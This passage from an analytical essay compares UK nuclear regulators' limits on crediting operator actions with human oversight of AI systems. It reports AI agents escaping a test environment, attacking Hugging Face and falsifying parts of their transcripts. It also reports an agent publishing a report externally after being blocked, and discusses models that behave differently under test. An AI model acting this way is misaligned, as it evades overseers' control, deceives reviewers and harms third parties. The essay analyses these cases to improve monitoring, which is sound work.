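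Even so, the inspector did not object to the design going ahead. The UK EPR was developed from a familiar type of reactor with a long operating record. The PSA suggested that human error made a limited contribution to the risk. Designers can also usually fix human factors problems without major changes to buildings or pressure equipment.

The argument from the probabilistic safety analysis is the weakest of these. Operator actions contributed 28 per cent of the calculated frequency of core damage, but most of the human error probabilities behind that figure had no supporting task analysis. The argument about late fixes is convincing for a confusing display, but less convincing for a water tank that turns out to be too small.

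The human factors chapter of EDF and AREVA's pre-construction safety report, *PCSR* (2012), grew from about 50 pages in 2009 to 136 by November 2012. ONR accepted the design that December. The acceptance is evidence of what ONR considered sufficient before construction, but not that crews will perform as claimed, because the licensee still had to settle the procedures, staffing and training that their performance would depend on.

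### The AP1000 and later designs

Human factors work also came late for Westinghouse's AP1000, another pressurised water reactor. According to ONR's *Completeness of the Human Factors Safety Case*, Westinghouse submitted a large amount of important analysis towards the end of Step 4, covering the causes of human error, misdiagnosis and violations, three subjects that had caused problems for the UK EPR. Inspectors had time only for a very high-level review, so ONR raised a GDA Issue.

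This was one of 51 issues that remained when Westinghouse paused the process in 2011. ONR records that the company returned in 2014 to resolve them, and the AP1000 received its design acceptance in March 2017. An issue of this kind may be unresolved because inspectors haven't had time to examine the evidence, rather than because they found a dangerous task.

ONR started assessing human factors earlier for the next two designs. It published *Step 2 Assessment of the Human Factors of Hitachi GE's UK Advanced Boiling Water Reactor* (2014) more than three years before it accepted the UK ABWR in December 2017, and *Step 2 Assessment of Human Factors for the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2018) more than three years before the UK HPR1000 completed its assessment in February 2022. An early review gives designers time to find specialists and start the work that EDF and AREVA had to squeeze into Step 4, though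 it cannot guarantee good analysis.

Current assessments have three steps. Step 2 covers the fundamentals of a design, and Step 3 examines the detailed evidence. The Rolls-Royce SMR, a 470-megawatt reactor, began Step 2 in April 2023, according to the Environment Agency. ONR published its *Step 2 Human Factors* report in June 2024, and the Nuclear Industry Association reported that the regulators were moving the design to Step 3.

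In December 2025, ONR published Step 2 human factors reports on two more small reactors, Holtec's SMR-300 (*Step 2 Assessment of Human Factors* (2025)) and the BWRX-300. The BWRX-300 report, also titled *Step 2 Assessment of Human Factors*, found no fundamental shortfall that could prevent ONR from permitting construction. Before giving permission, however, ONR would need to assess evidence for the designer's claims, either in a future Step 3 or for a particular site. A design can therefore receive a favourable Step 2 report and still have serious problems in individual tasks. For the UK EPR, analysts had to work through the 30-minute cooldown step by step before anyone reported that it would take at least 38 minutes.

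## How well people catch the failures of AI systems

ONR's inspectors have to judge operators who have not been hired yet, but people already oversee AI systems, so researchers can measure how often those people notice a failure. *Human oversight* means people monitoring, reviewing or stopping an AI system to catch its failures before they do harm.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

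AI coding agents write software and run commands on a user's computer, and many ask permission before each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people review these requests. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

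Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the command. They caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic offers to replace most of these requests, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

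| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have rejected about 16 of the 116 commands that it allowed. They rejected 6, or about one in twenty. This looks like the dependence that analysts find between human checkers, perhaps because some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and software. Adding a person after the classifier would have reduced the missed commands only from 116 to 110.

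Anthropic published the study to support a change to its own product, and both catch rates depend on which commands the researchers chose. The testers worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs, so a developer protecting a live database might look harder. The decline over a session fits the older vigilance research, but people who click quickly also reach 50 requests sooner, so some of the decline may reflect who the testers were rather than how long they had been working.

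### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less. In 2019, Green and Chen found that an algorithm's risk score did not make people's pretrial decisions more accurate. In a 2020 experiment, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

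*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Participants first made their own identification, then saw an AI recommendation and could change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0 per cent of cases, and cadets in 3.9 per cent.

These rates look much better than those of Anthropic's testers, but the tasks are very different. Participants who have to answer first must look at the evidence, which someone approving a command can skip. The experiment also counted only switches from a right answer to a wrong one, so it did not count cases where a participant had already made the same mistake as the AI. Nor did it test whether people notice a problem that the AI fails to mention, so the result does not mean that the cadets caught 96 per cent of the AI's errors.

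The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a more favourable attitude toward AI. Users of a coding agent have a similar incentive to approve requests, because rejecting one delays the work.

Experts may do better than these volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it gave experts tasks that suited their expertise. Five of the nine that did find it used online workers, who had little reason to care about the result, so poor motivation may explain part of the published effect. But a count of studies cannot show that experts are immune, because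 a small study can easily miss a moderate effect.

It is also unclear how much explanations help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested them in parole decisions and measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. That rate can be the same for good and bad oversight. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100. Someone who accepts its 90 right answers and rejects its 10 wrong ones agrees with it 90 times, but so does someone who accepts only 80 of the right answers and all 10 wrong ones.

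*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging AI output and concludes that it is difficult to give meaningful help to judges who know the system is usually right. Their trust is reasonable in most cases, so it is hard to tell them when to withhold it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance early, because their first experiences strongly affect how they use it later.

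### What approval rates show

Anthropic reports that people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests in everyday use. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes the problem of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 97 per cent figure alone does not prove that this happens. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99.9 per cent. Anthropic does not report how many real requests were dangerous, so the 97 per cent rate could come from careful users or from users who read nothing.

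Other figures from the same company make inattention a more likely explanation. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they do object when the question interests them (though many of these rejections probably concern preferences, not safety). Many users have also arranged to see fewer requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and 48 per cent had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nobody reviews individual commands in those sessions, and an approval rate does not include them.

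Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. An AI model also graded the harm.

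### Code review after output doubled

Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI tools to double their merged pull requests.

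| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company also had more active developers by the end, so for every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. Reviewers commented on about 65 of those, up from 39, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each now handled about twice as many pull requests. They approved most of the additional ones without comment.

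Despite this, He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of *reverts*, changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

The revert rate can stay flat even if review gets much worse. Suppose ten changes in every 100 are defective and reviewers catch six, so four get through. Later, better AI tools produce five defective changes in every 100, and reviewers catch one. Four still get through, although the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 60 to 20 per cent. AI reviewers could also keep the revert rate flat by catching defects that people now miss.

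The merge rate is even weaker evidence of quality, because it partly measures how strict the reviewers are. It would go up if they stopped reading and approved everything. Reverts depend on someone noticing a defect and deciding to undo the change, so they miss a security hole that nobody has found and a defect that a programmer repairs months later. He and colleagues acknowledge these limits and claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, which their evidence supports.

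The company is also a single case, with unlimited AI budgets and strong encouragement to use them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the study's term for a group of contributors with strong signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI cannot explain the whole difference.

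Some figures suggest that people review AI-written code more closely. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments than those from people, although agents' pull requests also merged faster on average. He et al. found about 9 per cent more human comments on AI-written pull requests than on similar ones by the same author. But comments are an imperfect sign of human attention. Software wrote about half of all comments at the company He et al. studied, and a person can comment on a variable's name while missing a defect.

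### How long OpenAI took to notice

Incidents show how well people catch failures when nobody has told them where to look. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Its agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without authorisation and about 700 had joined the attack.

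The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Unauthorised activity | Began | Human response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over an internal OpenAI service | 26 June | 27 June: staff investigate but let the test continue | 1 day |
| The same activity | 26 June | 5 July: OpenAI takes the service offline | 9 days |
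| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July: Hugging Face detects the intrusion and discloses it | At most 5 days |
| The same intrusion | 11 July | 20 July: OpenAI links it to its own agents | 9 days |

The nine-day delay in the last row depends on what counts as the start of the attack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the start to 9 July, which would make the delay 11 days. The intrusion had ended by 13 July, and OpenAI made the connection a week later, too late to stop it.

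The events of 27 June are probably the most useful for understanding oversight. A monitoring tool raised an alert within a day, and responders correctly traced it to agents using the service to exchange messages. The on-call staff then misjudged how serious the activity was and advised that there was no need to stop the test, an error that a faster alarm would not have corrected.

Information also failed to reach the right people. Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access. Nearly six weeks later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of those messages. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

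These delays are for whole organisations and include the time to raise an alert, investigate it and compare evidence with another company, so they do not measure how quickly a person assigned to watch one agent would react. Johnsen and Park (2025) observe in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* that people can take ten minutes to understand a crisis and act correctly. That figure comes from work on industrial and transport safety, and it does not include the time taken to notice the crisis.

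Nobody outside OpenAI has fully checked when its staff recognised what was happening, and the review by Wijk and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's investigation process. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed, so a person reading the logs might not always have seen what an agent had done.

### Catches that worked

People did stop some of this activity. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made the internal service unavailable, responders recognised a serious compromise and took the service offline. On 19 July, another alert showed that agents were gaining control of some of OpenAI's own systems. Within hours, responders were removing the accounts the agents had created, and by the next day they had found the link to Hugging Face. But the agents had been able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from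 OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face caught the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its software, which used AI to sort security signals, flagged a suspicious combination. Staff then removed the intruder's access and replaced the stolen credentials. The attack had spread over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the earlier alerts were too slow.

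Staff deserve credit for finding the intrusion and cleaning it up, but it is unclear whether they ended the attack or how much damage they prevented. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face had already dropped by 12 July, because many agents had reached the end of their runs and the attack was not producing what they were looking for.

Anthropic describes a smaller incident in which a classifier caught the problem and left the decision to a person. When Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. People who receive only a few such questions may give each one more attention than they would give a fiftieth routine request, but the 1,053-person experiment did not test this arrangement.

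### The missing counts

Like nuclear event records, AI incident reports leave out most of the problems that people caught, so they cannot be used to calculate a catch rate. Anthropic's researchers could calculate one in their experiment because they knew exactly how many dangerous commands they had planted.

A company could do something similar in real work by occasionally adding a harmless fake fault and recording whether the usual reviewer catches it. If reviewers caught all of 29 planted faults, the company could be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than one in ten faults of that kind. The tests would have to be rare enough that reviewers did not start looking for them, and the result would not cover kinds of fault that the company had not thought to plant.

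Researchers also need to record how much time reviewers had, how many items they had already checked and whether they could see the evidence behind the AI's output. Without those details, nobody can tell whether the gap between the cadets and Anthropic's testers came from the people, the task or the number of requests.

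## Applying the nuclear limits to AI safety arguments

Developers already rely on reviewers in their safety arguments, but nobody has good figures for how often reviewers miss an AI system's failures in real work. ONR's limits on operator actions suggest what evidence those arguments would need, though parts of the comparison between operators and reviewers are weak.

### Where AI safety arguments credit people

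The first AI safety cases were only sketches. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned against expecting high confidence from the 2024 sketches, which were meant to map the uncertainties.

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. The analysis took six months and covered nine representative routes to catastrophic harm. It found that current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring, so the safety argument depends partly on how good the monitoring is.

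Developers can also credit human judgements made during training. In debate training, AI systems argue over an answer and a judge rewards the better argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) assumes that human judgements, or simulations of them, reward correct answers reliably enough. A judge who keeps rewarding persuasive wrong answers makes something like a Type A error, because the resulting flaw in the system stays hidden until someone relies on it.

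OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

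Under these guidelines, people approve a run in advance and respond to alerts during it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), says that a dissenting reviewer writes a report looking for flaws in the safety case, and that each senior leader who reviews it can veto the run. It adds that a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

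Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must design the system so that people can notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

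Article 14 sets no response time or error rate. In ONR's terms, a working stop button helps make an action feasible but is not evidence that someone will press it in time.

### Proposals to borrow from other industries

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise current safety cases for frontier AI and recommend methods from established safety assurance, including nuclear practice. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, wants AI laboratories to have redundant systems that guard against human error, as nuclear plants and busy airports do.

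Qinghua Lu, a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, says in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have learned to manage high-risk systems. But Lu warns that their practices may not be enough as AI agents become more autonomous and harder to monitor.

These are general proposals. ONR wrote its limits on operator actions for nuclear sites. The applications to AI below are inferences from those limits, not recommendations by ONR or any of these people.

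### Four minutes to harm, twenty to review

Suppose an AI agent starts collecting a company's customer records and will send them to an outside server four minutes later. A monitor raises an alert after one minute, but a reviewer then needs 20 minutes to work out what is happening and order a stop.

These times are made up, but the time for the stop itself comes from a real system. OpenAI's Control Room authorises every request for model output in the company's research systems. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), Control Room cuts off a job within 35 seconds of receiving the instruction.

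| Event | Reviewer orders the stop | Monitor orders the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent starts collecting records | 0:00 | 0:00 |
| Alert | 1:00 | 1:00 |
| Order to stop | 21:00 | 1:00 |
| Model output ends | 21:35 | 1:35 |
| Records leave the company | 4:00 | Prevented |

The reviewer orders the stop 17 minutes too late, so the claim fails even on a best estimate that includes no thirty-minute wait. To order the stop in time, the reviewer would have to understand the alert and decide what to do within 2 minutes 25 seconds. The developer should therefore give the reviewer no credit and rely on the automatic halt, as ESS.8 would suggest for a fast fault.

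The safety case then needs evidence that the monitor works. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's classifier did far better than the human testers but still missed about one dangerous command in nine. The assumption that an alert comes within one minute may also be optimistic. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that, for frontier training runs, OpenAI's AI reviewer checks an agent's work at the end of each turn, and that the company is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. If the checks were 30 minutes apart and the agent started at a random moment, the chance of a check falling within the four minutes would be only 13 per cent.

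CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds do not include detecting the problem or deciding to intervene. For those stages, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and expects teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A team could meet both targets while the activity continued for an hour.

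An hour may be soon enough for an attack that develops over days. OpenAI replayed the July attack on Hugging Face through its expanded monitoring system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. People would have had plenty of time to respond, because the agents didn't breach Hugging Face until more than 30 hours after that point. The test favoured the system, since OpenAI had expanded the monitoring because of that attack. During an incident in September, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. A developer could use timings like these to support a claim about slow harms, and rely on automatic protection for fast ones.

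### Who can cancel a stop

Applied to AI, ONR's rule against cancelling a correct safety action would mean that anyone on duty could stop an agent, but nobody could restart it while the problem remained. Once the halt is automatic, restarting the agent becomes the reviewer's most dangerous action, because doing so wrongly could start the fault again, much like a Type B error.

If acknowledging an alert is enough to prevent the automatic pause under OpenAI's guidelines, a tired responder could cancel a warranted pause before understanding the alert. A safer rule would pause the run immediately and keep it paused until the responder had evidence that the alert was false. That evidence should come from a source other than the monitor, because the monitor can't independently verify its own alert.

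Stopping can also be unsafe. Control Room refuses all requests if its service fails, which suits research that can wait. But at Fukushima, the logic that closed valves when it lost a signal also shut off cooling. An agent halted while moving a hospital to new software could leave doctors without usable records, so the developer has to define a safe state for each kind of work. According to CIOL, the research job's code may also keep running after Control Room cuts off the model. If that code was already sending the customer records, it might continue to send them.

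### The reviewer's job, step by step

A task analysis would show where the 20 minutes go. The times below are made up.

| Step | Minutes (running total) | What the reviewer needs | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the alert | 3 (3) | A working phone and access to the system | Assumes it is another false alarm |
| Read the agent's actions | 5 (8) | A complete log that the agent cannot alter | Relies on a summary that omits a command |
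| Check what the agent may do | 5 (13) | A written statement of its permissions | Assumes that someone approved the access |
| Look for effects elsewhere | 4 (17) | Records from other systems | Checks only the agent's own log |
| Decide and order the stop | 3 (20) | A clear threshold and the authority to act | Understands the activity but underrates it |

OpenAI's on-call staff made the last of these errors on 27 June, when they advised against stopping the test. If a procedure had required them to stop any agent that took over a service outside its task, they would have relied less on their own judgement.

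Reviewers also need a log they can trust, since agents falsified parts of some transcripts from the July attack. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI now recommends storing transcripts where nobody can alter them. This would preserve the evidence, but a reviewer would still need time to read it.

The developer also has to provide enough reviewers. If 12 alerts arrive each hour and each takes 20 minutes to review, four reviewers would be busy all the time and eight would be busy half the time. Keeping eight on duty around the clock would take about 47 employees, assuming a 36-hour week and 80 per cent availability.

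Eight could be far too few under ONR's test of the most demanding scenario. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the July attack had raised one alert, reviewers would have had 233 hours of work. The developer would have to group related alerts and stop the agents automatically, because no practical on-call team could review every alert separately.

### Two reviewers who each miss a tenth

Suppose two people review every alert, and each misses 10 per cent of real failures. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. With THERP's formula for moderate dependence, the second reviewer's chance of missing a failure that the first has missed is:

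(1 + 6 × 0.1) ÷ 7 = 0.229

Both then miss about 2.3 per cent.

| Dependence between reviewers | Failures both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Moderate | 23 |
| High | 55 |
| Complete | 100 |

The THERP formulas have a weak basis even in nuclear plants, so these figures only illustrate the problem. Reviewers are likely to repeat each other's mistakes if they read the same AI-written summary, or if the second reviewer can see that the first approved the action. The word "separately" in Article 14 therefore matters as much as the requirement for two people. The dissent report in OpenAI's guidelines may add more than a second approval, because its author has to look for flaws. But the author and the senior leaders could all miss the same problem if they rely on the same test results.

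Layers of monitoring can also look more redundant than they are. In OpenAI's system for frontier training runs, an AI reviewer flags suspicious activity, an investigative agent examines it, and people receive the cases that seem to need human review. The AI layers make the workload manageable, but people cannot catch failures that those layers filter out. If the reviewer and the investigator each pass on 95 per cent of the real failures they receive, people see only about 90 per cent. If people catch 90 per cent of those, the system catches about 81 per cent overall.

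### How reliable a reviewer can claim to be

Reviewing an AI agent usually means diagnosing a problem from a screen. For such tasks, Frazer Nash gives a human error probability (HEP) of 0.1 to 1 without practical trials. That range comes from other kinds of work, but a developer without its own data would have little reason to claim a lower one.

The number of dangerous actions makes this a serious limit. Suppose agents take a million actions a month and one in 10,000 is dangerous. Reviewers face 1,200 dangerous actions a year, and if they miss a tenth, 120 get through. To let through only one a year, they would need an HEP of about 0.0008, which is below Frazer Nash's general limit of 0.001. With the same HEP, a reactor operator who had to act once in ten years would fail about once in 12,000 years.

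ONR's scrutiny of human error claims below 0.00001 would therefore rarely matter here. Developers would struggle to justify much larger numbers.

Validation is easier in one respect, because a developer can plant test faults in real work far more often than a nuclear plant can run a full simulator trial. But a new model might fail in different ways, and the developer would have to show that the old result still applied.

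### Where the comparison is weakest

Design basis analysis starts from a list of faults, and nobody has a complete one for AI agents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks produced new kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. Nuclear fault lists are incomplete too, which is one reason for severe accident analysis, but they draw on decades of experience with similar plants.

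Some AI failures may raise no alarm. ONR measures the time before an operator can be credited from the alarm, so without one the operator would never receive credit. An automatic halt triggered by the same alarm would also fail. The developer then needs something closer to the passive measures at the top of ONR's hierarchy, such as giving the agent no route to the outside world. OpenAI has concluded that frontier training should have no live internet access, but an agent that does useful work outside the laboratory often needs that access.

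AI systems change much faster than reactors, so developers have less time to collect error data before a new model makes the old data doubtful.

The hardest problem is that an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking this, with thresholds that would block a model. Pump failures do not depend on whether anyone is watching, and ONR's methods for predicting human error do not cover sabotage. Suppose nine failures in ten are obvious, and reviewers miss 5 per cent of the obvious ones and 55 per cent of the subtle ones, for an average miss rate of 10 per cent. If a system learned to fail only in subtle ways, the average would rise to 55 per cent, even though the reviewers were no worse at catching either kind of failure.

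These differences mostly make overseeing AI harder, so they are not a good reason to reject the nuclear limits. The limits also rest largely on human traits that do not depend on the plant. People need time to understand a surprise, lose attention when little happens and tend to trust a machine that is usually right. The evidence on AI oversight is thin, but it shows similar weaknesses.

The exact numbers transfer much less well. AI developers don't have to size water tanks, so thirty minutes has no special meaning for them. The American comparison of time available with time required suits them better. Some reviewers could also be credited with acting quickly, like ONR's crane driver. ONR's conditions for such an exception include a clear signal, little or no decision to make, no conflicting demands and clear feedback. A reviewer watching one agent, with instructions to stop it whenever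 it opens a payment page, might meet these conditions, but a reviewer approving a long series of unfamiliar commands would not.

### When a pause or an undo restores credit

Developers could reply that they can often pause an AI system, whereas a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. For example, OpenAI reported in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. After the incident on 20 September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

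A pause lets the developer credit the reviewer again if it happens before the harm and leaves everything in a safe state. In the customer records example, the automatic halt gives the reviewer as much time as they need to investigate. The developer can then credit the reviewer with deciding whether to restart the agent, if there is evidence that reviewers make this decision reliably. The developer still cannot credit the reviewer with preventing the original theft.

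Developers can also remove the deadline by making an agent wait for approval before each risky action. But Anthropic's testers reviewed commands under this arrangement and approved most of the dangerous ones. The pause gives reviewers time to check each action carefully, but the developer needs separate evidence that they do so.

Being able to reverse an action can also extend the deadline for catching it. Suppose the agent deletes the customer records instead of sending them out, and the company keeps backups for 30 days where the agent cannot reach them. Someone who compares the records with a backup every week would have four chances to notice the deletion. The developer could reasonably claim credit for this check after testing it, though a person who misses the deletion in the first week might miss it again for the same reason. Backups do not extend the deadline if the agent sends the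 records to a stranger, because restoring them would not make the records private again.

Even when a pause is safe, a reviewer may be as reluctant to interrupt an expensive training run as the supervisor at Davis-Besse was to start bleed and feed. An automatic pause helps with this too, because the reviewer then has to justify restarting the run rather than the cost of stopping it.
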